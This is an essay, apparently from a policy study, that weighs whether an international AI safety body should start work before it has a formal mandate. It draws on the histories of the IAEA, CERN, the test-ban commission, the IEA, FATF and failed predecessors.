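The former OECD official who wrote in IPS Journal in October 2026 recalls that in earlier crises, governments concentrated on the problem and on what a new body needed to do, rather than spending years negotiating texts. The article's examples are the International Energy Agency (IEA), which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s; the money-laundering body FATF; and the OECD's more recent framework against corporate tax avoidance.

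This argument also has three premises:

- Treaties take longer to conclude than AI takes to change.
- A body earns its mandate by showing that it is competent.
- Few states host frontier laboratories, so a small group can make a useful start.

The last of these is ambiguous. If the group includes the United States and China, it covers nearly all frontier developers. The middle powers that Chesterman and Hall have in mind host far fewer, so they need another source of influence. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest market access. According to PYMNTS's summary of their argument, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could join EU members in opening their markets only to companies that accept independent audits and testing before release.

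Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, wants countries to act without waiting for any international body. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asks every country to license AI companies immediately and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

### Why states choose formal or informal bodies

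In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal identify two features that make formal organisations useful. These are centralisation, meaning a stable structure and staff for joint work, and independence, meaning some autonomy to act in defined areas. An independent organisation can provide information or settle a dispute more credibly than rival states could themselves.

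In a later article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal explain why states often accept rules that are less precise or less binding. Precise, binding rules make a promise more credible, but they take longer to negotiate and restrict governments more. Softer arrangements suit uncertain problems because states can learn about the consequences before they commit themselves.

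Vabulas and Snidal, in *Organization without Delegation* (2013), examine informal intergovernmental organisations such as the G7 and G20. These have recognised members, regular meetings and a shared purpose, but no founding treaty and no independent secretariat. According to Vabulas and Snidal, states prefer informal organisations when they need speed or flexibility, or want to keep close control of information. Formal organisations are better at holding states to their commitments and managing work over many years.

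This research suggests that an informal body could assess risks or compare test methods, but that inspecting rivals would require a formal one. It also challenges the premise about secrets, because a government with sensitive information may prefer a small group it can control to a formal organisation with 100 members. British and American signals intelligence agencies agreed to share intercepted communications in 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined them. The agencies had detailed rules for handling the material, but no treaty or multilateral mandate.

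Six older bodies allow a further test of both arguments, because the order in which they acquired money, staff and powers can show whether a mandate has to come first. None is a complete model for AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many scholars think copying any single institution is inappropriate.

### The IAEA: a treaty with unused powers

The IAEA had a formal mandate from the beginning. Eighty-one nations approved its statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). In the meantime, a preparatory commission of 18 states drew up the first programme and budget. Its staff worked until the small hours, seven days a week, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The statute allowed the commission to borrow from the UN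 until the agency could collect dues from its members. The commission proposed an assessed budget of just under $3.5 million for 1958.

The treaty funded the IAEA but did not make states use the agency. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the treaty and then worked for the agency for more than two decades, writes that the political climate had changed so much by 1958 that the IAEA could not begin some of its main tasks. The General Conference had approved a safeguards division, yet the Board of Governors held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the division's first staff.

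The agency was also supposed to act as a bank for nuclear material. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union up to 50 and Britain 20, but almost none of it reached the agency because buyers found it simpler to deal directly with suppliers. In 1958 the United States accepted the inspection system of Euratom, the new Western European nuclear community, as a substitute for the IAEA's. Fischer judges that by 1961 none of the three main functions President Eisenhower had foreseen for the agency had produced results.

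The agency's inspections started small. In 1959 it applied its first safeguards, to three tons of natural uranium that Canada had supplied to Japan. Two years later the Board approved rules for research reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts. The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small Norwegian reactor, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Belfield cites this history as a reason not to expect too much of an AI agency in its early years.

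The IAEA gained a much stronger mandate with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose drafters could assign inspections to an agency that already had experience. It also owed this role to political events. France and China had tested nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had led the United States and the Soviet Union to look for common ground. Fischer finds a lasting pattern in which countries with advanced nuclear industries limited the agency's role when all was well and let it do more after accidents or violations.

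Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) likewise argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. It would still help to found a body before then, because its trained staff could use new powers at once, whereas a body founded after the crisis would first have to recruit.

### CERN: a small agreement before a large one

CERN is probably the best precedent for building first. In December 1950 its promoters obtained the first pledges, about $10,000 in total from the Italian, French and Belgian governments. Pierre Auger, a UNESCO official, then chose physicists to serve as consultants in a personal capacity, instead of asking governments to send representatives (Kowarski, 1961, *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*). By the time governments met formally in December 1951, the scientists had worked out the project's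 aims and initial costs.

In February 1952 eleven governments signed an agreement that set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory. They collected the necessary ratifications in less than three months, which Lew Kowarski, a physicist who directed one of the planning groups, attributes to the small sums involved. Signatories could take part fully before they ratified, and members could contribute money or services. Britain remained an observer but sent a "gift" and took a leading part in the financial planning.

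The permanent convention followed on 1 July 1953. Ratification took another 15 months, during which the provisional body did far more than its agreement had foreseen. It moved staff to Geneva and started excavating the site in May 1954, although it had no formal power to build a laboratory. That July, a British minister told Parliament that a few ratifications were still missing and that the interim organisation was continuing with design and preparatory work (Hansard, 1954). CERN had 120 staff when the convention entered into force on 29 September. The provisional council was then dissolved (CERN, *The European Council for Nuclear Research is born*).

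If ratification had failed, most of the work would have been wasted, but the member states had limited the possible loss. The provisional body spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3% of the 130 million that its staff expected the laboratory to need over seven years. Some scientists and engineers took a larger personal risk by leaving secure posts before the permanent organisation could legally employ them, relying on what Kowarski calls a "moral commitment".

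Kowarski gives three reasons for CERN's early start: a precise and ambitious goal, scientists who helped plan the organisation, and a modest legal framework that allowed work to begin before the full one was finished. He was one of CERN's founders, so he may have underestimated the role of luck. He adds that atomic energy attracted both public money and secrecy, so CERN's promoters chose a field of physics close enough to benefit from the interest but far enough from uranium to avoid the secrecy. An AI body could make a similar choice by studying published models and test methods, but not if its purpose was to test unreleased models.

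### The test-ban commission: monitoring without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, but the organisation that monitors nuclear tests has operated for decades. Its signatories created a preparatory commission by resolution in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature. The commission has legal personality and a technical secretariat in Vienna. Its annual budget is roughly $130 million, and the signatories pay assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's.

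The commission has completed about 300 of the 337 monitoring stations and laboratories that the treaty requires. The stations record seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Signatories receive the data and judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

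Governments evidently will fund expensive technical work for years without a treaty in force. But in this case they had already agreed on the treaty's text, so they knew exactly what they were paying for. The commission had a detailed mandate from the start, even though the legal duty not to test had not taken effect.

The commission's competence has not brought the treaty into force, so it still cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion. For several years from 2001, the United States also withheld the part of its contribution that paid for preparing these inspections, while continuing to support the monitoring stations. An AI body could face the same limit if governments liked its warnings but did not want its inspectors.

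### Three bodies with a home at the OECD

The IPS Journal article presents the IEA as an example of starting with the task. The IEA did begin that way, but it was founded by a treaty. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973. On 15 November 1974 the OECD's council created the agency, and three days later 16 countries signed an agreement that committed them to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a severe shortage. They applied the agreement provisionally from that day, as far as their own laws allowed, and it entered into force in January 1976. Members funded the agency through dues. They first released emergency stocks together in 1991, during the Gulf War.

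FATF is a better example of an informal start. The G7 leaders and the President of the European Commission created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 and invited eight other countries to take part. In April 1990 it published 40 recommendations against money laundering. The members paid for a small secretariat at the OECD and began to review each other's laws. In 2000 FATF began publishing lists of uncooperative countries, and after the attacks of September 2001 its members added combating the financing of terrorism to its tasks. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged all states to apply its standards. FATF operated under a series of temporary mandates until 2019, when ministers gave it a permanent one.

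The Global Partnership on AI also began informally but did not grow in the same way. Canada and France proposed it, and 14 countries and the EU launched it in June 2020 to support research and practical projects on responsible AI. The OECD hosted its secretariat, while Canada, Quebec and France paid for support centres in Montreal and Paris. The partnership produced reports and gained members, but it gained no authority over governments or companies. It still had no independent mandate in July 2024, when its members merged it with the OECD's own work on AI. The merger may have reduced duplication.

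All three bodies could start quickly partly because the OECD already provided a legal home. Many projects that seem to have been built before they had a mandate therefore used an older organisation's mandate to hold money and sign contracts.

| Body | What existed first | Who paid at the start | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Statute in force in 1957 | Member states, through assessed contributions | First safeguards in 1959; much wider inspections under the 1968 treaty |
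| CERN | Agreement on a provisional council, 1952 | European governments | Convention and full legal powers in 1954 |
| Test-ban commission | Signed treaty and a resolution of its signatories, 1996 | Signatories, through assessed contributions | A working monitoring network, but no on-site inspections |
| IEA | OECD decision and a treaty applied provisionally, 1974 | Member states, through dues | Treaty in force in 1976; first joint release of oil in 1991 |
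| FATF | G7 decision, 1989 | Participating governments | Public lists in 2000; permanent mandate in 2019 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Joint declaration, 2020 | Mainly Canada, Quebec and France for the support centres | No new powers; merger with OECD work in 2024 |

### Attempts that failed

Most of these bodies are well known because they survived, so their record makes both routes look safer than they are. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that more than a third of intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. Failures among informal bodies are harder to count because their members can simply stop meeting, so a comparison of the two routes will probably miss more of the informal failures.

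The first attempt to control nuclear energy began with a mandate. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of international control. The United States wanted an international authority with strong powers before it gave up its weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) dates the failure of these efforts to 1948. But physicists who served the commission as experts met each other and learned to work with diplomats, and according to Kowarski, some of them used those contacts to start CERN.

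Trade negotiators had a similar experience. In March 1948, 53 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it and the organisation never came into being. However, a smaller group of countries had already begun applying a provisional tariff agreement, the GATT. Its secretariat was formally the interim commission for the failed organisation. The agreement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

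A mandate can also produce talks that achieve little. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes the UN expert groups on cyber security, which first met in 2004. They agreed on 11 voluntary norms by 2015, but the next round deadlocked over self-defence and humanitarian law. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. The column concludes that the main adversaries must take part in negotiating such norms, but that a process based on their consensus is too slow for AI. Both lessons seem right, and they make an agreement between the United States and China harder to do without.

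Informal cooperation can fail when an important government loses interest. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate began in 2006 as a voluntary arrangement that included the United States, China, India and Japan. It had no binding targets, and its members ended it in 2011. IPS Journal's own example, corporate tax, is also discouraging. The countries in the OECD's framework agreed on a minimum rate of 15% in 2021, but the article says the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States on his return to office.

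### How far the premises hold

The premise that states need a body's powers to be defined before they share secrets or money with it is weakest for scientific assessment. Reviewing published research requires few secrets and little money, and the Safety Report had both experts and funding without a multilateral mandate. Voluntary testing does require secrets, but governments and companies can protect them by contract, as the national institutes already do. Participants in joint tests need clear rules about who sees the results, though not necessarily a treaty. The premise is stronger for compulsory inspection. Even the test-ban commission, the strongest example of starting work early, had a full treaty text before its members agreed to pay for it each year.

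Experts seem more willing to take risks than the mandate-first argument assumes. CERN's staff moved to Geneva before their employer had full legal powers, and academics have joined AI assessments on much looser terms. But testers of unreleased models might handle trade secrets and accuse powerful companies of endangering the public, which CERN's physicists did not do. For voluntary tests, an existing organisation or a national institute could provide the necessary contracts and protection. Standards work usually needs less, because experts can write a test method without seeing a confidential model. Inspectors who enter a company against its wishes would need immunities and confidentiality rules from the first visit.

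A joint mandate reduces a host's control but does not remove it. The United States insisted on an American as the IAEA's first director general, and the Soviet Union feared that he would run the agency as an instrument of US policy, but he criticised his own government for bypassing the agency. WAICO has a founding treaty, but its headquarters will be in Shanghai (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), and some governments will suspect that China dominates it. An assessment can partly answer such suspicions by using open methods and authors from many countries, and outsiders can repeat voluntary tests on public models. The host's influence matters more when a body sets standards that affect excluded countries. FATF had only 16 founding members, yet it later put pressure on countries that had no say in writing its rules. The host's influence also matters for inspections,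 because few governments would admit inspectors they thought were working for a rival.

Many treaties move more slowly than AI develops, but not all do. The IEA's members reached an agreement 13 months after the embargo began and started applying it at once, though they were a fairly small group of oil importers facing the same shortage. The test-ban treaty requires a long list of ratifications and is still not in force. An AI treaty could save time through provisional application or a short list of required ratifications, but neither would help if the main governments opposed it. Only compulsory inspection has to wait for a treaty. Assessments, tests and technical standards can start without one, and informal bodies can update them more quickly.

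Competence helps a body earn a mandate, but it isn't enough. FATF's standards were useful to governments that wanted to protect their financial systems, and its tasks expanded. The test-ban commission has probably demonstrated more technical skill than any AI body, but the United States and China have not ratified its treaty. An AI standards body could gain wider acceptance as FATF did. Good assessments and voluntary tests could persuade states to fund more of the same work, but they would not necessarily persuade a government to open its own laboratories to outsiders.

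A small group of states can do much of the work if it chooses tasks that suit its members. The IEA's members could protect themselves from oil shortages without including the oil producers, and countries that mainly use AI could likewise compare tests of public models and warn each other about incidents. They could also agree on standards for access to their markets, if those markets were large enough and their governments stayed united under pressure. Assessment has even less need of the states that host frontier laboratories, because most of the evidence is public. Only compulsory inspection requires those states to take part from the start.
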